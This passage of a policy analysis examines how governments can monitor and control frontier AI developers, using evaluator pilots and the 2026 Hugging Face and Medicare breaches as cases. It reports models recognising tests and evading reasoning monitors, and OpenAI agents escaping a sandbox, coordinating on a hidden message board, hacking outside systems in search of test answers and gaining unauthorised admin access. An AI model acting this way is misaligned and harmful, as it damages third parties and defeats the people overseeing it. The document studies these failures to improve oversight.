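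METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That gives an evaluator an incentive to soften its criticism even if nobody threatens it, and METR deserves credit for criticising the redactions anyway. A public inspector with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to weigh criticism against access.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. The table compares two of these pilots with METR's study at Anthropic. It draws on Bot Mutiny, Brinsa, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*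 (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Redactions | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
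| Other limits | Anthropic may decline requests for information | No publication of results about internal-only models | No publication of what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| May the evaluator explain how the limits affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. That falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September, and Mowshowitz suspects OpenAI of retreating from the pledge. He still welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details, so it is too early to say that the promise is broken.

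The rule about staff conversations has a reasonable purpose, because an employee can be mistaken about what happened in another team. But it also lets OpenAI decide whether a remark that is hard to document becomes public. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something, which should make frequent refusals embarrassing.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, it would tell OpenAI and give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It could not publish the result, even though outside pressure would do the most good before release.

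### Who receives the findings

Monitoring supports public control only if the findings reach someone who can act on them for the public. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which may well make the models safer but is closer to consultancy than to oversight. In METR's earlier pilot with several developers, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company received a private report and approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

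An AI developer can withhold information from a public body, as a dispute in the British Parliament shows. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the company's reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026) said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

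Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is good, because the danger of helping rivals is a reason not to publish the evidence but doesn't explain why legislators can't read it in private. A stronger objection would be that every additional reader is a security risk. METR itself disclosed in August that thieves had stolen a key to its account for using public models, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

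That objection favours sending the evidence to a regulator with secure systems and technical staff, which could then brief legislators. The European Commission comes closest to that role, because its July regulation lets it demand the same access as a developer's employees. Britain's AI Security Institute has suitable staff but no such power. A Commons committee can formally call for papers, but it has few practical ways to get them from a company abroad.

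METR can partly fill the gap by sharing what it has learned about testing. It gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office and works with the British institute. But teaching officials how to evaluate a model doesn't give them the right to see a particular company's evidence.

Conclusions can still be useful when the evidence has to stay secret, provided they are specific. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that developers make definite safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. One of the claims Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to subvert control during internal use. A legislator could act on a finding that this claim was false without seeing any code, whereas a general statement that OpenAI "takes monitoring seriously" would not help.

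### When a model recognises the test

Tests of a model's behaviour are informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so the speeds it records are lower than the speeds people usually drive. A model can likewise detect that a task looks artificial, and it may have learned in training that good behaviour earns approval in such situations.

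Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *q* of real tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests and always behaves well when it does. Testers will then see it misbehave in

*q* × (1 − *r*)

of their tests. If *q* is 10 per cent and *r* is 90 per cent, they will see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind gives a more precise measurement of the wrong number. A later model might also score better because it is safer or because it recognises more tests, and the score alone can't distinguish between the two.

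Developers' own documents indicate that this problem arises in practice. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model often said it might be under evaluation, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra described more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

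A model that recognises a test may behave just as well elsewhere, so recognising it isn't proof of bad intentions. But regulators can't assume the model will behave as well outside the test, and its written reasoning doesn't always reveal what it has recognised.

Records of real work avoid much of the problem of test recognition, because the model produced them while doing real tasks. Those records are inside the company, so test recognition makes embedded access more valuable and weakens a system that relies on a government test just before release. Tests of ability are somewhat less vulnerable. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is less reassuring, because the model might have recognised the test and held back.

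### Can people oversee a system they don't understand?

A more basic objection is that overseers must be able to judge the system they oversee, and people may soon be unable to. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume a "rough cognitive comparability" between those who govern and those they govern. Voters know less about interest rates than central bankers do, for example, but legislators can follow a central bank's reasons, compare its results with its goals and change its mandate.

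Rost asks whether these controls would work on a superintelligent AI with authority over a limited area of government. The six requirements are legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the system, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. Rost finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might repair two of these failures by limiting the AI's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two need new political theory, because citizens could not follow the AI's reasons and would have no effective way to contest its power.

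Legislatures and courts would also weaken together as checks on AI, because both depend on the same ability to judge it. When overseeing a central bank, a court can catch what a legislature misses, but adding a court doesn't help much if neither can understand the AI.

Rost writes about an AI that governs, so the argument doesn't apply directly to an agency regulating a frontier model on a company's servers. But a regulator could face a similar difficulty if it had to decide whether a model's plan was safe and nobody on its staff could understand it.

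Advocates of a pause, among others, reply that some limits need no such understanding. A regulator can cap the computing power a developer uses, restrict who has access to a model, cut the model off from the internet or keep it off the market. In 1377 the city of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made travellers from plague areas spend a month in isolation before entering. Officials could enforce this by counting days and watching the harbour, although nobody identified the bacterium that causes plague until 1894.

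Because Ragusa acted without understanding the disease, it delayed healthy travellers, and its rule for people did nothing to stop rats. A limit on computing power would likewise hold back some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

Someone also has to decide when to lift the limit. A regulator can keep a model off the market indefinitely without understanding it, but needs some reason to believe the model is safe before approving its release. The reply therefore answers Rost's objection well for emergency stops and caps, but the objection remains serious for licensing. Regulators may be able to narrow this gap in understanding by using weaker AI systems they trust, and Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors partly succeeded in overseeing stronger models.

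For now, getting permission to look is often a more urgent obstacle than understanding what is there. METR's staff could understand much of what they saw at Anthropic, though some of it had several plausible interpretations. Members of Parliament were not given comparable access.

### Indicators of poor monitoring

- The regulator first hears about most serious incidents from the press or from a company announcement. If it learned of only two out of ten through mandatory reports or its own monitoring, it depends on journalists and goodwill for the rest. The true share may be worse, because nobody can count incidents that never came to light.
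- Reports arrive long after the developer noticed the problem. The slowest reports matter more than the average, since companies have most reason to delay the worst news.
- Inspectors never have access without warning. A company that knows the date and subject of every visit can prepare for it. An inspector who can choose a day's records at random learns more about normal practice.
- Nobody outside the company has repeated its most important safety tests. A regulator could publish the share of such tests that an independent team has reproduced, and how often the results differed.
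- Companies often refuse evaluators' requests. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined, which would make refusals easy to count if other evaluators did the same.
- A company's private reports are more worrying than its public ones. Only somebody who has read both can check this, so a regulator that never sees the private version can't rule it out.
- Findings about unreleased models go only to the developer. A public body then learns of a danger after release, when it has fewer ways to prevent harm.

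Good monitoring can make some of these figures look worse at first. If reported incidents double after a new law, developers may have become more careless, or they may have started reporting what they used to keep quiet. A regulator can tell the difference more easily if it also tracks the incidents that outsiders discover first. If developers are merely reporting more, that number should stay level or fall.

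## How to find which condition has failed

A government that fails to prevent harm from an AI system usually has several weaknesses at once. It may have had too few inspectors, a law with gaps, and legislators who disagreed about what to do. Before paying for more inspectors, a legislature needs to know whether they could have acted on their findings.

Economists who advise poor countries face a similar problem. In *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco criticised the long lists of reforms that these countries are given. They recommended finding the "binding constraint", the obstacle whose removal would raise growth the most. When companies invest little, for example, either finance is too expensive or too few projects are worth financing. Brazil had promising projects and very high interest rates, so it needed cheaper finance. El Salvador could already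 borrow cheaply, but its companies saw few good investments, so lowering the cost of finance further would have done little to raise investment.

None of the four conditions for control over AI can substitute for another, so fixing one may achieve little while another is still failing. By contrast, a country with two obstacles to growth will often grow a little faster after removing one of them.

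### Four questions and a test

An investigator first names the public body, the decision it should have made and the date by which that decision had to take effect. "The government failed" is too vague, because one authority may not have known of a danger while another knew but had no power to act. The investigator then asks four questions in order.

1. Did the body know about the danger early enough to act?
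2. Could it have made its decision, and put it into effect, by the deadline?
3. Did the law give it the power to enforce the decision?
4. Did it have enough political support to use that power?

The first condition that gets a "no" is a candidate for the one that failed. We can test this condition by imagining it repaired and everything else unchanged. If the outcome would have been different, that is the condition to fix. If not, we also repair the next condition that gets a "no", and continue until the outcome changes. We then remove the repairs one at a time, in case any was unnecessary. Those that remain are the smallest set that would have worked.

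The questions are in order of events, not of importance. Because monitoring comes first, it will be identified as the likely failure in most cases, including those where a well-informed agency could have done nothing. Support comes last and is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows how legislators would have treated an agency that never tried to act.

A later handbook by Hausmann, Bailey Klinger and Rodrigo Wagner recommends looking for workarounds, because people go to trouble and expense to get around a binding constraint. For example, factories buy generators where the power grid is unreliable. By the same logic, US officials' use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that their binding constraint was the lack of a suitable legal power.

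### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off so that the results would be accurate. The models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The earlier warnings in the timeline come from OpenAI's technical report, which Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) summarises. The date of the attack comes from James's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (2026). Its size comes from the California complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

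| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board. They let the test continue | Nothing |
| Weekend of 11 July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days | Nothing |
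| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had stopped the intrusion itself, announced it | Somebody had hacked Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud systems | No more than before |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The source of the attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The earlier warnings too |

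California is a good place to start because OpenAI has its headquarters there and the state had a frontier AI law in force. The decision to examine is an order to stop the test, and the order had to take effect by 11 July.

Nothing published suggests that any Californian official knew of the danger by then, so monitoring may be the condition that failed. Suppose SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the alert of 27 June. The law normally allows 15 days, so the report could have arrived on 12 July, when the attack was under way. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have arrived by 30 June, leaving 11 days to act. Italy's data protection authority took ten days to move against ChatGPT in 2023, so a prepared regulator could have acted in time.

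But California's officials had no power to stop a test. They could have asked OpenAI to stop, but its staff had looked at the same alert and seen no reason to. Better monitoring alone would have given the state a chance to persuade the company but no way to overrule it. A power to halt tests would have been just as useless alone, because nobody in government knew about the test.

The smallest fix that might have worked is therefore a duty to report such alerts within about three days, combined with a power to pause a test. Even then, an official would have had to take a message board more seriously than OpenAI's staff did. Much the same diagnosis applies to the European Commission, which could not enforce the AI Act until three weeks after the attack. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers tests at all.

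Once a missing condition has been found, the next step is to ask why it was missing. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the attack below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's author, Scott Wiener, blames Governor Newsom's veto of the stronger SB 1047. Eight of California's members of Congress had also intervened over that bill.

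Wiener's argument is stronger on reporting than on stopping the test. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. That might have covered the June alert. But its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation. The coalition's defeat in 2024 therefore explains much of the monitoring gap in 2026, but less of the lack of power to stop the test.

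### The same breach, a different decision

The diagnosis changes if the decision is about what should happen to OpenAI afterwards. Everybody knew who was responsible from 21 July, when OpenAI made its announcement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, 118 days after the announcement. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

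In this case, the state had the information and spent the time investigating. The court has not yet ruled, so the risky practices could continue for months unless OpenAI stops them voluntarily, as it says it is doing.

Bonta is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, under provisions much older than frontier models. California's Unfair Competition Law also lets him rely on violations of other statutes, so he may be working around a weak SB 53 less than his choice of older law suggests. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint names two defendants and says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If each incident counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be a little over $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a false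 statement reached, which would produce a far larger sum.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was between 63 and 121 days, depending on the exact dates. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

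The first decision to examine is whether to close the hole in the portal and check whose data the agent had reached. The government didn't know about the breach, so monitoring is again the condition that may have failed, and this time the test confirms it. If OpenAI had reported the breach within three days, officials could have secured the portal at once. They needed no power over OpenAI to do that, and nobody would have opposed it. The agent did little damage, but a thief could have used the same weakness at any time that summer.

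How monitoring should be repaired depends on when OpenAI noticed the intrusion. If it knew in June, Australia needed to require OpenAI to report it. If it noticed only in September, a reporting duty would have changed nothing, and OpenAI needed to monitor its agents better. The portal's own security also seems to have missed the intrusion, whereas Hugging Face caught its intruders without OpenAI's help.

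Ordinary data-breach laws are poorly suited to such cases. They generally require the organisation that lost the data to report the loss, on the assumption that the intruder is a criminal who won't. When the intruder is an AI agent, the company running it may learn of the breach first, and a law can require that company to report it.

Stopping OpenAI from running agents that behave like this is a different decision, and earlier knowledge would not have been enough for it. The missing condition was authority. Australia had decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws instead of passing a separate AI act, and even a strong Australian act could not easily stop work on servers in California. Australia could fix only part of this lack of authority without American help.

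### The EU, the US federal government and California

The two breaches give a rough standard for comparing governments. In the table, "strong" means that a condition would probably hold in a similar case, "partial" means that it would hold in some circumstances, and "weak" means that it would probably fail. The entries cover only frontier models, as of early December 2026.

| Condition | European Union | US federal government | California |
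|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring infrastructure | Partial. The Commission can demand an employee's level of access, but it has few evaluators and developers decide which incidents look serious enough to report | Weak. The federal testing centre sees a model only if the developer agrees | Weak. The state's reporting duty missed the attack on Hugging Face, though a later investigation uncovered much more |
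| Response time | Weak. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation | Partial. Officials suspended Anthropic's models quickly in June, but Congress has passed no frontier AI law | Partial. Bonta sued within four months, but a court order could take much longer |
| Binding legal authority | Partial. The Commission can fine a developer or remove a model from the market, but may have no power over tests | Weak. Export controls can block access to a model but set no safety standard | Weak. SB 53 has no power to stop a model, so the state has to persuade a judge |
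| Durable coalition | Partial. Frontier duties survived the omnibus, while other duties slipped by at least a year | Weak. Supporters of regulation can defeat a moratorium but have not agreed on a law | Partial. The legislature keeps passing AI bills, but a governor vetoed the strongest |

The EU's monitoring is the hardest entry to judge because the evidence conflicts. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, says OpenAI did disclose the attack to the AI Office, so Benifei's complaint may be about timing. Herbosch thinks this attack was reportable under the Act but future ones may not be.

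The Commission received a report about thousands of OpenAI agents that allegedly took over a German website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). It received no formal report about the RubyGems incident, though it knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* explains that the Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. A clearer definition would cost much less than more inspectors, and it would have to come first, because inspectors can't pursue a late report if the company wasn't required to file one.

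A bigger budget for the US federal government's testing centre would fail the repair test, because developers could turn away a centre with 500 staff as easily as one with 50. California needs both a lower reporting threshold and a power to pause tests, and each would be much less useful without the other.

The table would look worse for Europe if it covered AI in general. National authorities do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, and 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be, although the deadline was August 2025.

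### When inaction is a choice

A public body that knew of a danger, had the time and power to act, and decided not to may have exercised control, even if the public later regrets the decision. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is an example. He could have signed the bill, he published his reasons for vetoing it, and Californians who disagreed could vote for a successor with other views.

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff also had evidence and the power to act, and chose to let the test go on. But they answered to a company, and the public had no way to learn about the decision or reverse it.

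An official's inaction is more likely to be a real choice if the records show that somebody whom voters or their representatives can replace decided against acting, based on the evidence available at the time. It also matters whether developers would have obeyed the opposite decision. A minister who says "we chose to trust the company" when the law allowed nothing else did not have a choice. When an agency holds back for lack of support, the reason matters. If the public opposes action, the agency is doing its job, but if a developer has threatened to have the agency's budget cut, it has lost control.

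Failures look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time. OpenAI wrote in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". According to California's complaint, the company lost control of agents more than 80 times, and few of those incidents can have been as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator that paused every such test would have stopped many that did little harm. That may still be the right policy, but anyone who recommends it should consider the disruption from all the pauses.

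### When no news is ambiguous

A lack of fines, like a lack of orders, can mean either compliance or weak enforcement. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 by releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation doesn't establish a violation, but if a state leaves a specific public complaint like this unanswered for a year, its lack of fines starts to suggest weak enforcement.

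Random checks are a better way to tell whether developers are complying, because a regulator that makes no checks learns nothing from a lack of fines. Suppose a tenth of the reports that developers owe the regulator were missing or false. An inspector who checked 30 at random would find at least one problem about 96 per cent of the time. If the 30 checks turned up nothing, the regulator could reasonably believe that most developers were complying.

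### Conditions that weaken or repair each other

The repair test holds everything else constant, which is realistic over a few weeks but not over a few years. Late detection leaves less time for a decision, so a monitoring failure can make a competent agency look slow. A weak coalition may leave the agency short of staff, which then looks like a monitoring failure. A one-off grant for more inspectors would then help only until the next budget.

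Legal authority can also fix inadequate monitoring. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged over 80 incidents to investigators but had made only 27 public. If that is right, official questioning roughly tripled the number of known incidents. So a government that wants to know more may do better to give its existing officials the power to demand answers than to set up a new monitoring programme.

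A visible failure can create support that was missing before. Within weeks of the attack, fifteen states had joined a coalition demanding answers from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. The next day, Fortune reported that OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In June, weak support might have seemed the main obstacle to a stronger Californian law, but by September that diagnosis was much less convincing.

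Someone making a diagnosis should therefore run the test twice, once for the weeks of the crisis and once for the years before it. For the attack on Hugging Face, the first test shows that a report and a legal power were missing. The second traces at least the missing report to the 2024 veto.

### Two other instruments

To compare how well institutions govern AI, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the six requirements from the earlier paper on superintelligence to six existing arrangements: the oversight of sentencing software in American courts, the FDA's regulation of medical AI, the EU AI Act, international nuclear inspection as an analogy, Britain's AI Security Institute and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost asks one question per requirement about each arrangement and rates it strong, adequate, strained or failing, for a total of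 36 ratings.

Rost rates the oversight of sentencing software as strained on legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination, and adequate on the other three. A defendant can't inspect the program that helps decide the sentence, but only because it is a trade secret. A court order to disclose it would solve most of that problem. Rost rates the FDA as strong on accountability because it can see the evidence, question manufacturers in public and withdraw their products.

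Rost finds that legitimacy and freedom from domination come under strain more consistently across the six arrangements than the ability to correct a system or the resilience of the institution. Rost also finds that the kind of secrecy changes as systems become more capable. Disclosure works for sentencing software but much less well for a frontier model that changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.

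Rost presents these patterns as hypotheses. One person made all the ratings using their own framework, and another analyst could reasonably disagree in borderline cases. The arrangements for the most capable systems also tend to have the weakest designs. Voluntary commitments might fail because frontier models are hard to understand or simply because the commitments are voluntary, and six cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

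The ratings measure how far an arrangement falls short of a standard, but they don't identify which shortfall caused a particular failure. None of the six requirements directly covers response time or a lasting coalition, so an agency could score well on all of them and still issue its order a month after the attack. But Rost's questions about legitimacy and domination cover problems that the four diagnostic questions miss, since a secretive agency that answered to nobody could get four "yes" answers.

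Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, evaluate policies at an earlier stage, while they are still proposals. Their tool measures how strongly a proposal emphasises each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. They built the scoring rules from experts' advice and computer analysis of policy documents, and use them to benchmark commercial language models. They worry that legislators already ask chatbots to score bills, even though the answers vary with the wording and the chatbot's value judgements are hidden.

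The tool is designed not to measure whether a policy would work, so a bill could score very highly on safety even if it gave its regulator no staff. The tool's method could still be adapted to diagnose which condition has failed by replacing the five goals with the four conditions. Software could then search hundreds of bills for reporting deadlines, powers to halt a model and guaranteed funding. A legislator who knew that California lacked a power to pause tests could quickly find the bills that would create one.

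### What independent raters would have to do

Other people might diagnose the two breaches or fill in the table differently from the same facts. Rost's ratings have the same weakness, and Rost calls extending the analysis to independent raters the most important next step. The same is true here.

The raters would need to work separately, using the same file of dated facts for each case. They would answer the four questions and name the smallest set of repairs for each one. Some should be able to read the languages of the countries they rate, since Rost had to leave out China for lack of Chinese language skills. None should depend on money from a developer involved in a case they rate.

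Raw agreement between raters would be misleading, because monitoring is the first question and will often get the first "no". Suppose two raters each blame monitoring in 60 per cent of cases, authority in 20, response time in 15 and support in 5. They would agree 42.5 per cent of the time by luck alone. If they actually agree in 70 per cent of cases, a standard measure called Cohen's kappa gives

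(0.70 − 0.425) / (1 − 0.425) ≈ 0.48

where 0 is what luck would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. A result of 0.48 is moderate, and well short of what a legislature should want before it rewrites a law.

The cases should include successes. If raters also find several "no" answers where a government did stop a dangerous model in time, the questions don't distinguish failures from successes. To reduce hindsight bias, some files should end before the outcome. Raters could get the Hugging Face file as it stood on 10 July, mixed in with alerts that turned out to be harmless, and say whether they would have paused the test. If most would have let it run, a faster report and a power to pause would probably not have prevented the attack, and the diagnosis above is wrong.

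Raters can agree and all be wrong, so the best evidence would come from predictions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a short reporting deadline but a narrow definition of loss of control. If monitoring depends more on that definition than on the deadline, the Act probably won't require the next escape that damages only computers to be reported as a loss of control. If New York's regulator does get prompt mandatory reports of such escapes, the diagnosis gave the definition too much weight.
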